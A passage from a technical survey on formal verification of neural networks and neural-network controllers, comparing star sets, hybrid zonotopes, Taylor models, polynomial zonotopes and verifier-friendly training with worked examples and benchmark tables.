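The vector c is the centre and the vectors v₁ to vₘ are the basis vectors. Each row of Cα ≤ d is a linear constraint on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. Allowing other linear constraints lets stars represent many more sets. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) showed that every bounded convex polyhedron is a star.

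For a linear layer, the verifier replaces c with Wc + b and every vᵢ with Wvᵢ, and leaves the constraints unchanged. This step is exact and takes about as much computation as it would for a zonotope. A polyhedron stored only as a list of faces is much harder to transform, which is one reason general polyhedra are slow on networks.

Cuts are exact too. To keep only the points with h·x ≤ g, the verifier substitutes the formula for x and gets one more constraint on the coefficients:

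α₁(h·v₁) + … + αₘ(h·vₘ) ≤ g − h·c.

For example, adding the constraint α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 to a square with x = α₁ and y = α₂ cuts it along its diagonal. The resulting star is exactly a triangle, which no zonotope can represent.

Finding a range takes longer for a star set than for a zonotope, because the verifier has to solve a linear program that maximises h·x over all coefficients α satisfying Cα ≤ d. One program may take a fraction of a millisecond, but the verifier needs up to two per neuron to find out whether the neuron is unstable, and it has to repeat them for every star.

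### Splitting at every kink

To pass a star through an unstable ReLU exactly, the verifier cuts it where the neuron's input is zero. It keeps the positive part as it is, and in the negative part it sets the neuron's coordinate to zero. Each part is a star with one more constraint. With k unstable neurons, this produces up to 2^k stars.

In the one-dimensional loop, the next state is x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), and the starting set is the star x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first neuron splits this star into a part with α ≥ 0 and a part with α ≤ 0. The second neuron is stable on each part, so it causes no further split. The next state is 0.5α on both parts, which gives the stars [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0]. The two unstable neurons therefore produce two stars instead of four, and the number stays at two in later steps because neither star crosses zero.

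Real networks also produce far fewer stars than the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 hidden neurons, so they could have up to 2^300 activation patterns, but for one network and one set of inputs, Tran and colleagues computed a reachable set of only 421 stars.

Exact stars also give every input that leads to a violation, whereas a simulation or an integer program would usually return only one. A star's inputs and outputs share the same coefficients, so the verifier can apply the constraints that describe the unsafe part of the output to the original centre and basis vectors. Tran and colleagues did this for a property that the network violates. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe region, and computing all the inputs that led there took about a second once the reachable set was known.

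A closed loop is harder to verify because the splits compound. If every star split in two each control period, one initial star would become 2^50 stars, or about 10^15, over the 50 periods of the cruise-control benchmark.

### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can avoid the splits by relaxing each unstable neuron. For an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, it adds a new coefficient y for the output and requires

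y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's graph. DeepZ's strip is larger, and DeepPoly uses only one of the two lower lines at a time. With the triangle, the verifier keeps a single star and adds one coefficient and three constraints to it for each unstable neuron.

In the one-dimensional loop, let a stand for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(−x). The verifier maximises x − 0.5a + 0.5b subject to

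- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (x + 1)/2,
- b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x, b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The objective is largest when a is as small and b is as large as the constraints allow, so a = max(0, x) and b = (1 − x)/2. For x ≥ 0 the objective is then 0.25x + 0.25, which reaches 0.5 at x = 1. For negative x it is 0.75x + 0.25, which stays below 0.25. By symmetry the minimum is −0.5, so the radius is 0.5, which is the true value. Repeating the step gives a radius of about 0.001 after ten steps, which is also correct.

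Zonotopes with the standard slope gave 0.75 on the same loop. α-CROWN also reached 0.5, but only after searching for the right slope. The triangle includes both lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, so it needs no search, and the linear program can use whichever line helps. But the verifier has to solve two linear programs with three variables and eight constraints, while with the zonotope it only had to add three numbers.

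The range is exact, but the star still contains pairs of state and next state that cannot occur. At x = 0, it allows a next state of 0.25, although the true one is 0. In networks with several layers, such errors can also widen the final range.

NNV, the verifier maintained by Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, therefore offers both methods and some in between. The complexity of exact analysis is exponential in the number of unstable neurons (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, *NNV3*, 2026). *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, describes a relaxed star with an adjustable parameter. The relaxed star gives a larger set than the triangle does, except when the parameter is zero and the two coincide.

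NNV usually starts with the fastest method. In the 2026 competition for network verifiers, it first ran simulations to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried a relaxed star, then a tighter approximation, and finally the exact method. For networks too large for any of these, it can use sampling instead, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### ACAS Xu, then and now

Tran and colleagues tested star sets on 17 true claims about ACAS Xu networks. They ran the exact method on 90 processor cores and the approximate methods on one.

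| Method | Claims proved | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 of 17 | 0.05–0.10 |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | 6 of 17 | 5.3–6.4 |
| Star with triangle relaxation | 16 of 17 | 5.5–13.8 |
| Exact stars, 90 cores | 17 of 17 | 6.3–1,481 |
| Reluplex | 17 of 17 | 42–5,986 |

The approximate star proved almost everything and was on average 118 times as fast as Reluplex, the exact solver. Exact stars were about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, mostly because they used many cores. On the one network for which Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores, exact stars took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds.

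The speed of the DeepPoly-style method is less informative because Tran and colleagues reimplemented it in NNV. Their version found each neuron's range by solving optimisation problems, which is usually much slower than DeepPoly's own backward substitution.

ACAS Xu also suits exact methods because its networks have only five inputs. Tran and colleagues ran a second test on classifiers of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, and measured the largest change to every pixel under which each method could still guarantee the answer. On a network with 140 neurons, this was 0.0036 for exact stars, 0.00269 for the approximate star and 0.00248 for zonotopes. On the four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method reached the one-hour time limit. Zonotopes and approximate stars gave the same guarantee on the two networks with a single hidden layer, so the triangle's advantage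 appeared only in deeper networks.

Verifying ACAS Xu has since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 claims, 139 of them true. Three tools settled all 186, including PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes and splitting. The star-based tool nnenum, from Bak's group at Stony Brook University, proved all 139 true claims and refuted 44 of the 47 false ones. NNV proved 130 and refuted all 47. CORA, another zonotope tool that splits, proved 137. Zonotopes did badly in 2019 partly because the tests used a single unsplit zonotope for each claim, so the older table overstates how much these networks need stars.

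Star tools did worse on claims about control. One benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controlled system is valid everywhere in a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved all six of its true claims, NNV proved one and nnenum proved none. In a second benchmark on the stability of learned controllers, α,β-CROWN proved 68 claims and NNV proved none. A likely reason, at least for the certificates, is that the claims cover very large sets of states, on which many neurons are unstable at once.

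NNV came fifth overall and nnenum eleventh of thirteen, though nnenum entered only about half the benchmarks. vibecheck, which Bak's group built over two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It combines stars with zonotopes, optimised linear bounds, integer programming and splitting on a GPU. Some of the original proponents of star sets now use them alongside other methods.

### Hexatopes and octatopes

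Most of the running time of exact star analysis goes into solving linear programs to find neuron ranges. Verifiers can avoid many of them with a prefilter, a simpler set that they propagate alongside each star. If a zonotope enclosing the star shows that a neuron's input can't change sign, the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program for that neuron.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, looked for a better prefilter between zonotopes and stars. Hexatopes and octatopes are both stars with restricted constraints. In a hexatope, every constraint on the coefficients has the form αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, as in ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Miné's octagons use the same constraints as octatopes, but here they apply to the coefficients, so the verifier can still send the set through a linear layer exactly.

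The restriction turns range finding into a shipping problem known as minimum-cost flow:

1. Each coefficient becomes a town.
2. Each constraint αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes a road from town j to town i, with unlimited capacity and a price of b per unit.
3. The weights in the expression that the verifier wants to maximise become supplies and demands.
4. The price of the cheapest shipment that meets all demands equals the maximum.

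To bound a single difference such as α₁ − α₃, the verifier finds the shortest path from node 3 to node 1, which is the same calculation that closes an octagon. For an expression such as 2α₁ − α₂ − α₃, it sends two units of flow to node 1, one from node 2 and one from node 3, along the paths with the smallest total weight. Octatopes, like octagons, need a second node for the negative of each coefficient, which doubles the number of nodes. Algorithms for this minimum-cost flow problem have better worst-case guarantees than those for general linear programs.

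Splitting a star at a neuron adds a constraint that usually involves many coefficients with arbitrary weights, so it doesn't fit the restricted form. The verifier must either ignore the constraint, which leaves the prefilter too large, or solve more linear programs to tighten the prefilter. The table gives the number of linear programs for one ACAS Xu network and one property.

| Prefilter | For neuron ranges | For tightening | Total |
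|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, cuts ignored | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, tightened | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

A perfect prefilter would still have left 1,886 range computations, for neurons that really are unstable. Octatopes are the most precise prefilter, but tightening them takes more linear programs than they save. In all seven test cases, the zonotope that ignored cuts needed the fewest linear programs in total, and octatopes needed more than using no prefilter.

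The flow algorithm was also slow in practice. On another network, the commercial solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds per range, solving the problem as an ordinary linear program. The flow solver, from a Python library, took about 1.9 milliseconds and failed on 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. Bak and colleagues expect better software to close this gap, and they may be right, since they compared a heavily optimised product with a general-purpose library. But faster flow computations would not reduce the number of tightening steps, so octatopes also need a better way to handle cuts.

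### Many pieces in one object

Constrained zonotopes add linear equations on the factors of a zonotope. The square cut along its diagonal needs only one additional factor e₃ and one equation:

e₁ − e₂ = e₃ − 1.

Since e₃ lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side lies between −2 and 0, which forces e₁ ≤ e₂. Any inequality can be rewritten as an equation this way, so constrained zonotopes and bounded stars describe the same sets.

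Hybrid zonotopes add binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1, to constrained zonotopes. For example, x = 2f + e with a binary f and an ordinary e describes two separate intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. Each choice of values for the binary factors gives one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary factors can be a union of up to 2^k constrained zonotopes. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced this representation for plants that combine linear equations with logical switches, where the reachable set branches whenever a switch can go either way. The size of the description grows only linearly with the number of operations. The toolbox *pyspect* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes because their unions, intersections and complements are also hybrid zonotopes.

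A hybrid zonotope can represent the two line segments of a ReLU's graph exactly, using one binary factor, four ordinary factors and three equations. Nine unstable neurons therefore add 9 binary factors, 36 ordinary factors and 27 equations, whereas a list of star sets could have 512 entries.

Much of the work this saves is only postponed. To find a range or check whether the set intersects the unsafe region, the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer program, and in the worst case the solver tries every combination of the binary factors. In the one-dimensional loop, both neurons are unstable at every step, so after ten steps the hybrid zonotope has 20 binary factors and about a million combinations. Only two of them describe more than a single point, and a list of stars would contain just those two. A good solver discards the others quickly, but it has to do so again for every new query.

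*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* by Zhang and Xu lets the user set the number of binary factors. The controllers in question are recurrent, which means that they carry a memory from one control period to the next. Treating the memory and the new input as independent would cause dependency loss, so the method joins them through the factors they share. It then proceeds as follows:

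1. Bound every neuron's input with CROWN. Exact bounds would take two integer programs per neuron, and the looser ones do not make the final set any less exact.
2. Score each unstable neuron by the area of its triangle, which is −lu/2.
3. Give the neurons with the highest scores a binary factor, up to a limit that the user sets.
4. Use the triangle relaxation for all the others.

A neuron with inputs in [−1, 1] has a score of 0.5, while one with inputs in [−0.1, 2] has a score of 0.1 and is replaced by the triangle relaxation first. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit covers all unstable neurons.

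The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. The number of unstable neurons is 3, 5, 6 and then 9 in the four steps after the start, so a limit of 9 gives exact sets throughout, while a limit of 2 gives visibly larger ones. Because the method stores the starting state and the later state together, the verifier can also work backwards, restricting the later state to a danger region to find which starting states lead there in five steps. A modern solver can easily handle nine binary factors, but a feedforward controller with 100 neurons that acts 50 times could produce thousands.

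### Exact networks and inexact plants

Critics object that an exact analysis of the network matters little when analyzing the plant requires approximation anyway. How much precision this approximation loses depends on the plant.

If the plant is linear and the action stays constant between readings, the state at the next reading is a linear function of the current state and action. Stars and hybrid zonotopes pass through this step without loss, so the analysis of the whole loop can stay exact at the moments when the controller reads the state. A safety claim also covers the time between readings, so verifiers compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that each enclose the states reached during a short stretch of time. Those sets are over-approximations even for linear plants.

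*Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) combines exact stars for the controller with flowpipes for linear plants. A flowpipe segment covers a span of time, but the controller reads the state at a single instant, so passing the whole segment to the network would add states that cannot occur at that instant. Jiang instead transforms the initial set to that instant, which avoids much of the wrapping.

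A nonlinear plant turns flat faces into curved ones, so neither stars nor hybrid zonotopes can represent its next set exactly. Exact network analysis therefore removes only part of the new error in each round. If relaxing the neurons adds 0.009 per round and the plant adds 0.001, exact analysis cuts the new error by 90%. If those amounts are swapped, it cuts the error by only 10%, because the linear programs remove only the smaller source of error. Stars and hybrid zonotopes also cannot exactly represent the outputs of networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which are not piecewise linear.

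Splitting can still make linear approximations of the plant more accurate, because they have less error on smaller sets. But the splits occur where the network switches from one linear function to another, so a resulting set may be just as wide as the original in the direction in which the plant is most nonlinear.

Another approach is to replace the plant with a piecewise-linear model. Zhang and Xu did this for the two carts, combining controller and plant into one large ReLU network for which the computed sets are exact. The carts' own equations are linear and could have been used directly, but a nonlinear plant has to be replaced by some model. A proof that covers the real plant must then bound the difference between plant and model and include it as a disturbance, which makes the set an over-approximation again.

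## The case for polynomial sets: Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Unlike stars and hybrid zonotopes, polynomial sets can curve to follow a nonlinear plant. Their supporters care even more that a polynomial can carry the action's dependence on the state through both the network and the plant. They argue that dropping this dependence causes the worst loss of precision in a closed loop.

Matthias Althoff, Niklas Kochdumper and Tobias Ladner use polynomial zonotopes in the tool CORA. Verisig and POLAR use Taylor models. Christian Schilling, Marcelo Forets and Sebastián Guadalupe combine Taylor models with ordinary zonotopes in JuliaReach.

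### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an error interval I, called the remainder. It encloses a function f on a box of inputs if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. In reachability analysis, x is the starting state and f(x) is the state the loop reaches from it at a given time. This function rarely has a formula, but a verifier can still enclose it.

For example, suppose the Taylor model is −0.5x² + 3x + [−0.1, 0.1] with x in [−1, 1]. The reachable states lie in [−3.6, 2.6]. The Taylor model also gives a much narrower range for each starting state. From x = 0, the loop can only reach [−0.1, 0.1]. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound that depends on the starting state a functional over-approximation, as opposed to a range over-approximation, which only bounds the whole set.

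To add two Taylor models, the verifier adds their polynomials and their remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and moves all terms above a chosen degree into the remainder. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the limit is degree 2, the product of x and x² becomes the interval [−1, 1], which no longer depends on x.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope can scale a generator by a product of factors instead of a single factor, and the same factor can occur several times in the product. The points (a, a²), for instance, form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. Kochdumper and colleagues give a larger example:

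x = 4 + 2a + b + 2a³b + c

y = 4 + 2b + 2a³b

The factors a and b are dependent, meaning they may occur in several terms. The factor c is independent and belongs to a single generator. The independent part is an ordinary zonotope, so it can rotate without wrapping, while the remainder of a Taylor model is a box.

Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, but computing its exact range for every neuron would take too long. Kochdumper and colleagues use a quick bound instead. If a term's exponents are all even, the product of its factors lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the product lies between −1 and 1. The verifier adds up the terms' ranges as if the terms were independent. For x in the example, this gives [−2, 10], although the true range is [0, 10].

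### One control period

Kochdumper and colleagues follow the usual procedure for a control period, but with polynomials at every step:

1. Bound each neuron's input and approximate the activation function on that range by a quadratic.
2. Bound the difference between the activation and the quadratic, and add it to the neuron's output with a new independent factor.
3. Repeat this layer by layer. The result is the action as a polynomial in the same factors as the state.
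4. Join state and action, matching their shared factors.
5. Approximate the plant's equations by polynomials, with a bound on the error, and apply them to the joint set for one period.
6. Drop the action and merge small terms if the set has too many.

In the one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, both ReLUs have inputs in [−1, 1]. One of the quadratics that Kochdumper and colleagues offer for this case is 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. It equals the ReLU at both ends of the interval and lies 0.25 above it at the kink. The verifier lowers the curve by half of that gap and adds an error of ±0.125. With x = e, this gives

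ReLU(x) → 0.25e² + 0.5e + 0.125 + 0.125a

ReLU(−x) → 0.25e² − 0.5e + 0.125 + 0.125b

The action is −0.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The squares cancel, and the next state is

x′ = 0.5e − 0.0625a + 0.0625b.

Its radius is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for the zonotope and 0.5 for the true set.

Trapiello and colleagues use a different quadratic, 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625, which has an error of only ±0.0625 on this interval and gives a radius of 0.5625. They prove that the error of their quadratics is at most three-eighths that of the best straight strip. Their polynomial sets, called symbolic polynotopes, give every factor a permanent label, as their symbolic zonotopes do.

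A Taylor model that uses the first quadratic does equally well in the first step, giving x′ = 0.5e + [−0.125, 0.125], again with a radius of 0.625. The difference appears in the second step. If the state has a remainder of ±r, the controller cancels half of it, so the true contribution to the next state is ±0.5r. But basic Taylor-model arithmetic treats the remainders of state and action as unrelated and adds them, which gives at least ±1.5r, so the remainder grows by at least half per step.

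| Set | Radius after 1 step | Radius after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1.5 | 58 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Taylor model, basic arithmetic | 0.625 | more than 4.8 |
| Polynomial zonotope, first quadratic | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| Polynotope, second quadratic | 0.5625 | 0.003 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A Taylor model thus preserves the link between state and action only in its polynomial, so tools that use Taylor models have to keep the remainder very small. Much of their development has gone into this.

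### From ReachNN to POLAR

The first tools to propagate polynomials through the control loop approximated the whole network at once. Sherlock fitted a polynomial to samples of the network's output, and ReachNN used Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values on a regular grid. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *POLAR* that such methods cannot handle more than a few inputs because they have to sample the whole input space.

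The sigmoid satisfies a simple differential equation, so Verisig rewrote the network as a dynamical system and analysed it together with the plant, using a Taylor-model tool designed for plants. This preserved the link between the plant's state and the controller's output, but every neuron became another state variable, which made the analysis slow.

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR instead pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Verisig 2.0 approximates each activation by its Taylor polynomial, so it can't handle ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. POLAR can also use Bernstein polynomials, which need no derivatives. A Bernstein polynomial never lies below a convex function such as ReLU. For ReLU, the gap is widest at zero, where ReLU itself is zero, so the polynomial's value there is the exact error bound.

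POLAR also delays wrapping inside the network. It stores the remainder's original box and the product of the matrices that later layers apply to it, instead of enclosing the remainder in a new box after each layer. Huang and colleagues tested these symbolic remainders on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, using polynomials of degree 2. The width of one coordinate's final remainder fell from 0.00075 to 0.00013, while the running time rose only from 229 to 233 seconds. POLAR still turns the remainder into an ordinary interval at the network's output, which loses the part of the link that the remainder carries.

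### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach has to convert between Taylor models and zonotopes in every control period. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) works out what precision these conversions lose and how to avoid most of the loss.

Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope loses its curvature. One of their examples is

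p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

with both variables in [−1, 1]. The linear terms become the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) without loss. Each square lies in [0, 0.6], so the verifier replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3. This moves the centre to (2, 1.5) and adds the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), which have no connection to x₁ and x₂.

Converting a zonotope back to a Taylor model can lose even more precision. A zonotope with many generators generally has no exact Taylor model, so the usual workaround is to enclose it in a box first. This discards every relation between the variables, and repeating it every control period soon makes the result useless.

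Schilling and colleagues avoid the box with what they call structured zonotopes. For n variables, a structured zonotope has n generators that can point in any direction and n more along the axes. The first n become the linear part of a Taylor model and the rest become its remainder, so converting a structured zonotope to a Taylor model is exact. The zonotope goes through the network, but the verifier keeps the original Taylor model of the state and attaches the new action to it. The curvature lost in converting the state to a zonotope therefore affects the action but not the state.

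The link between state and action is still lost, because the new action has its own variables. In the one-dimensional loop, adding the zonotope's range of actions to the states as if the two were unrelated gives a radius of 1.75, which is worse than the radius from plain intervals. Splitting the starting set reduces this loss, because each piece then has a narrower range of actions.

Schilling and colleagues had to split on two benchmarks. On the unicycle, the analysis without splitting failed because one coordinate slightly exceeded its target range. With 24 pieces, the proof succeeded in 93 seconds. On TORA, a cart with a rotating weight inside, JuliaReach needed many more pieces and took 34 minutes. The method was nevertheless the first to solve every problem in the 2021 competition.

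### Running times from 2021 to 2023

Kochdumper and colleagues compared polynomial zonotopes with these results. The table gives running times in seconds for ReLU controllers.

| Benchmark | State variables | Sherlock | JuliaReach | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 526 | 93 | 3 |
| TORA | 4 | 30 | 2,040 | 13 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
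| Airplane | 12 | failed | 29 | 7 |

The other tools' times come from the earlier paper, whose computer was somewhat slower, but hardware can't explain a factor of 30 or 150. On the unicycle, JuliaReach took about four seconds per piece, so nearly all of the difference came from having to split.

On a cruise control with a tanh network, most of the reported speed gap between POLAR and polynomial zonotopes probably came from settings or implementation, not from the type of set. Huang and colleagues reported 312 seconds for POLAR, and Kochdumper and colleagues reported 2 seconds for polynomial zonotopes. But Wang and colleagues later measured about 4.5 seconds for single-threaded POLAR-Express, which uses the same method as POLAR for tanh networks, and 3.7 seconds for CORA.

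Wang and colleagues ran seven tools on up to 30 problems, and POLAR-Express settled all of them, proving 26 claims and refuting four. They also combined α,β-CROWN with Flow*, a Taylor-model tool for plants, so that the network analysis passed on only a range of actions. This combination refuted two claims and proved none. The result is strong evidence against discarding how actions depend on the state, but not against linear bounds, because tools like CROWN-Reach keep that dependence by passing the bounds themselves to the plant analysis.

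POLAR-Express chose the settings for the competing tools, which may have favoured its own tool. It also reports apparent soundness errors in the version of CORA it used. On a quadrotor, CORA's computed sets did not contain all the simulated states, and on another benchmark its results disagreed with those of the other tools. Both CORA and JuliaReach have changed since, so their results in the 2026 competition are a better guide to their current performance.

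None of these comparisons shows whether the gains come from preserving the link or from using curved sets. Trapiello and colleagues used symbolic zonotopes, which preserve the link but have flat faces, to verify the unicycle and TORA without splitting. This took 21.4 and 1.5 seconds, although only for discrete-time versions of the plants. On these benchmarks, the link seems to have mattered more than the curvature. Trapiello and colleagues tested their curved sets only on networks without a plant.

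### Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials

A sigmoid can switch gradually between two modes of a controller. Its formula is 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), and a smaller τ makes the switch sharper. The function is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers x = ±iπτ. A Taylor polynomial around a point m is only reliable within the distance from m to the nearest such singularity, which here is

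d = √(m² + π²τ²).

This distance is the width limit that Xie and Alanwar proved for Taylor polynomials. If the set extends further than d from its centre, raising the degree eventually makes the error bound worse. The limit is tightest at m = 0, where the controller switches. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, but their degree must grow roughly in proportion to the width of the set.

For τ = 1 and m = 0, the limit is π, about 3.14. The table shows the largest error for each of three kinds of polynomial on the slightly wider interval [−4, 4], where the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1.

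| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR uses as its alternative to Taylor polynomials, also have no width limit, but they improve slowly as the degree rises.

Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials turned "unknown" into a proof for two closed loops, an oscillator whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²) and a system with damping adjusted by a sigmoid. Neither contains a neural network. Xie and Alanwar used polynomial zonotopes and degree 4 for both. Both state variables had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. The Taylor sets blew up after about 20 steps, while the Chebyshev sets lasted all 100. On smaller starting sets, both polynomials gave proofs. Neither polynomial gave a proof for a pendulum, and both did for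 an orbit problem. Interval arithmetic proved none of the six cases.

For neural networks, the clearest gain from replacing Taylor with Chebyshev polynomials was on TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers, where the certified starting set became 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide. But this gain appears only for starting sets much wider than the published one. With one controller, the Taylor version kept its sets bounded until the starting box was 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version until it was 102 times. At the published width, the two computed sets agreed to eight digits. Chebyshev polynomials also didn't increase the size of the starting set that met the published safety limit, because the true trajectories reached that limit before the choice of polynomial mattered.

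ReLU has a kink instead of a complex singularity, and the Chebyshev version gave no gain on a ReLU controller. It did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

The quality of the error bounds matters too. In Xie and Alanwar's first closed-loop runs, Chebyshev polynomials widened the starting set by a factor of 1.33 to 1.38 relative to Taylor polynomials. The factor fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after Xie and Alanwar tightened the Taylor version's error bounds.

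All of these certificates apply to a discrete-time map, which advances the plant one step at a time with a standard numerical formula. They do not yet prove anything about the continuous plant. For that, the verifier would also have to bound the formula's error and enclose the states between steps. This work is the same for both polynomials, so the comparison is fair.

### The number of terms

The main drawback of polynomial sets is that they grow. If a neuron's input is 0.5 − 0.5s₁ + s₁s₂, the quadratic that Trapiello and colleagues use turns these three terms into seven. In general, squaring a sum of h generators adds h(h + 1)/2 new ones.

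Using a quadratic in every layer also doubles the polynomial's degree at each one. The cruise control starts with four uncertain quantities, and after its five hidden layers the polynomial has degree 32. A full polynomial of that degree in four variables has 58,905 terms. That count covers only the first of 50 control periods and excludes the factors that each neuron adds for its own error.

Verifiers therefore have to simplify. Taylor-model tools move terms above a fixed degree into the remainder. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network, and their method can also switch from quadratics to straight lines in later layers. For the ACAS Xu networks, they used quadratics in only the first two of six layers and also used splitting.

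Simplifying a polynomial set can destroy the dependencies between variables that the polynomial was meant to preserve. In the example by Kochdumper and colleagues, x and y both contain the term 2a³b, which cancels in the difference x − y = 2a − b + c, so the difference lies in [−4, 4]. If the verifier replaces that term with an independent error of ±2 in each coordinate, the quick bound gives the same ranges for x and y as before, but the range of x − y doubles to [−8, 8]. If the claim is about the gap between two cars, the wider range could cause a false alarm where the verifier would otherwise have found a proof.

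A higher degree can still be worth the extra terms it adds. The table shows POLAR's running times on the quadrotor, with symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials switched on.

| Radius of starting set | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 231 s | 251 s | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 289 s | 287 s | 304 s |
| 0.2 | failed | 394 s | 396 s |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | 1,271 s |

Going from degree 2 to degree 4 added 17% to the running time on the smallest set, and degree 4 succeeded on the larger sets where degree 2 failed. Enlarging the starting set increased the running time far more than raising the degree did. Even so, these methods become slow with many state variables. POLAR-Express took almost nine minutes on the quadrotor with 12 threads, compared with less than three seconds for the six-variable cruise control.

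Raising the degree eventually stops helping. Xie and Alanwar found that from about degree 8, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions failed at the same width on the system with sigmoid damping, although simulations showed that the true sets stayed small. Both versions store their accumulated error in an upright box and re-enclose it at every step, so the wrapping effect returns. To address this, Xie and Alanwar propose the tilted boxes that Lohner developed in the 1980s.

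## The case for training the controller to suit the verifier

Engineers can train a network that a box or a single zonotope is precise enough to verify, instead of using richer sets to verify a difficult one. This is possible because the engineers who need the proof often train the controller too, and many different networks can do the same job.

Lukas Koller, Manuel Wendl, Tobias Ladner, Matthias Althoff and other CORA developers at the Technical University of Munich train controllers with zonotopes. Most of the evidence on which domain to train with comes from image-classification researchers, who have trained with intervals since about 2018.

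### Same actions, different proofs

The controller in the one-dimensional loop computes u = −0.5x with two unstable neurons. On the starting states [−1, 1], the network

u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

gives exactly the same actions with one stable neuron, since x + 1 is never negative there. A zonotope passes through this network without error, so the next set is [−0.5, 0.5] instead of [−0.75, 0.75]. Ordinary training doesn't favour either network, because both earn the same reward. To favour the second, the training has to include the enclosure:

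1. Surround a training input with a small set, usually a box of radius ε.
2. Propagate the set through the network.
3. Compute a loss from the output enclosure, based on its size or its worst point.
4. Work out how the loss changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The last step works because propagating a set uses only operations such as matrix products, absolute values and maxima, which have derivatives almost everywhere. With intervals, for example, shrinking a weight towards zero narrows the output. The enclosure used in training doesn't have to be sound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

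### Training on the worst case

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Interval training computes a range for every score, then takes the lowest possible score l for the correct class and the highest possible score uᵢ for each wrong class i. The loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l)).

Suppose the correct class has a score in [1, 3] and the only other class has a score in [0, 2]. The loss is about 0.31 at the centres of these intervals and about 1.31 in the worst case. Reducing the worst-case loss separates the intervals, and once they no longer overlap, they prove that the answer is correct for the whole input box.

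Interval bounds are loose, so this loss penalises many networks that are robust. A later method, SABR, propagates a smaller box inside the original one. The resulting bounds are unsound but distort training less.

### Training on the size of a zonotope

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, penalise the size of the output set directly. Their loss is

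(1 − τ)·(ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/ε)·(size of the output zonotope),

where τ lies between 0 and 1. A zonotope's volume is hard to compute, so they measure its size by the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. The first term moves the centre towards the right answer and the second shortens the generators.

They compared this loss with other methods on small colour photographs in which each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of test images for which a single unsplit zonotope proved the answer correct.

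| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|
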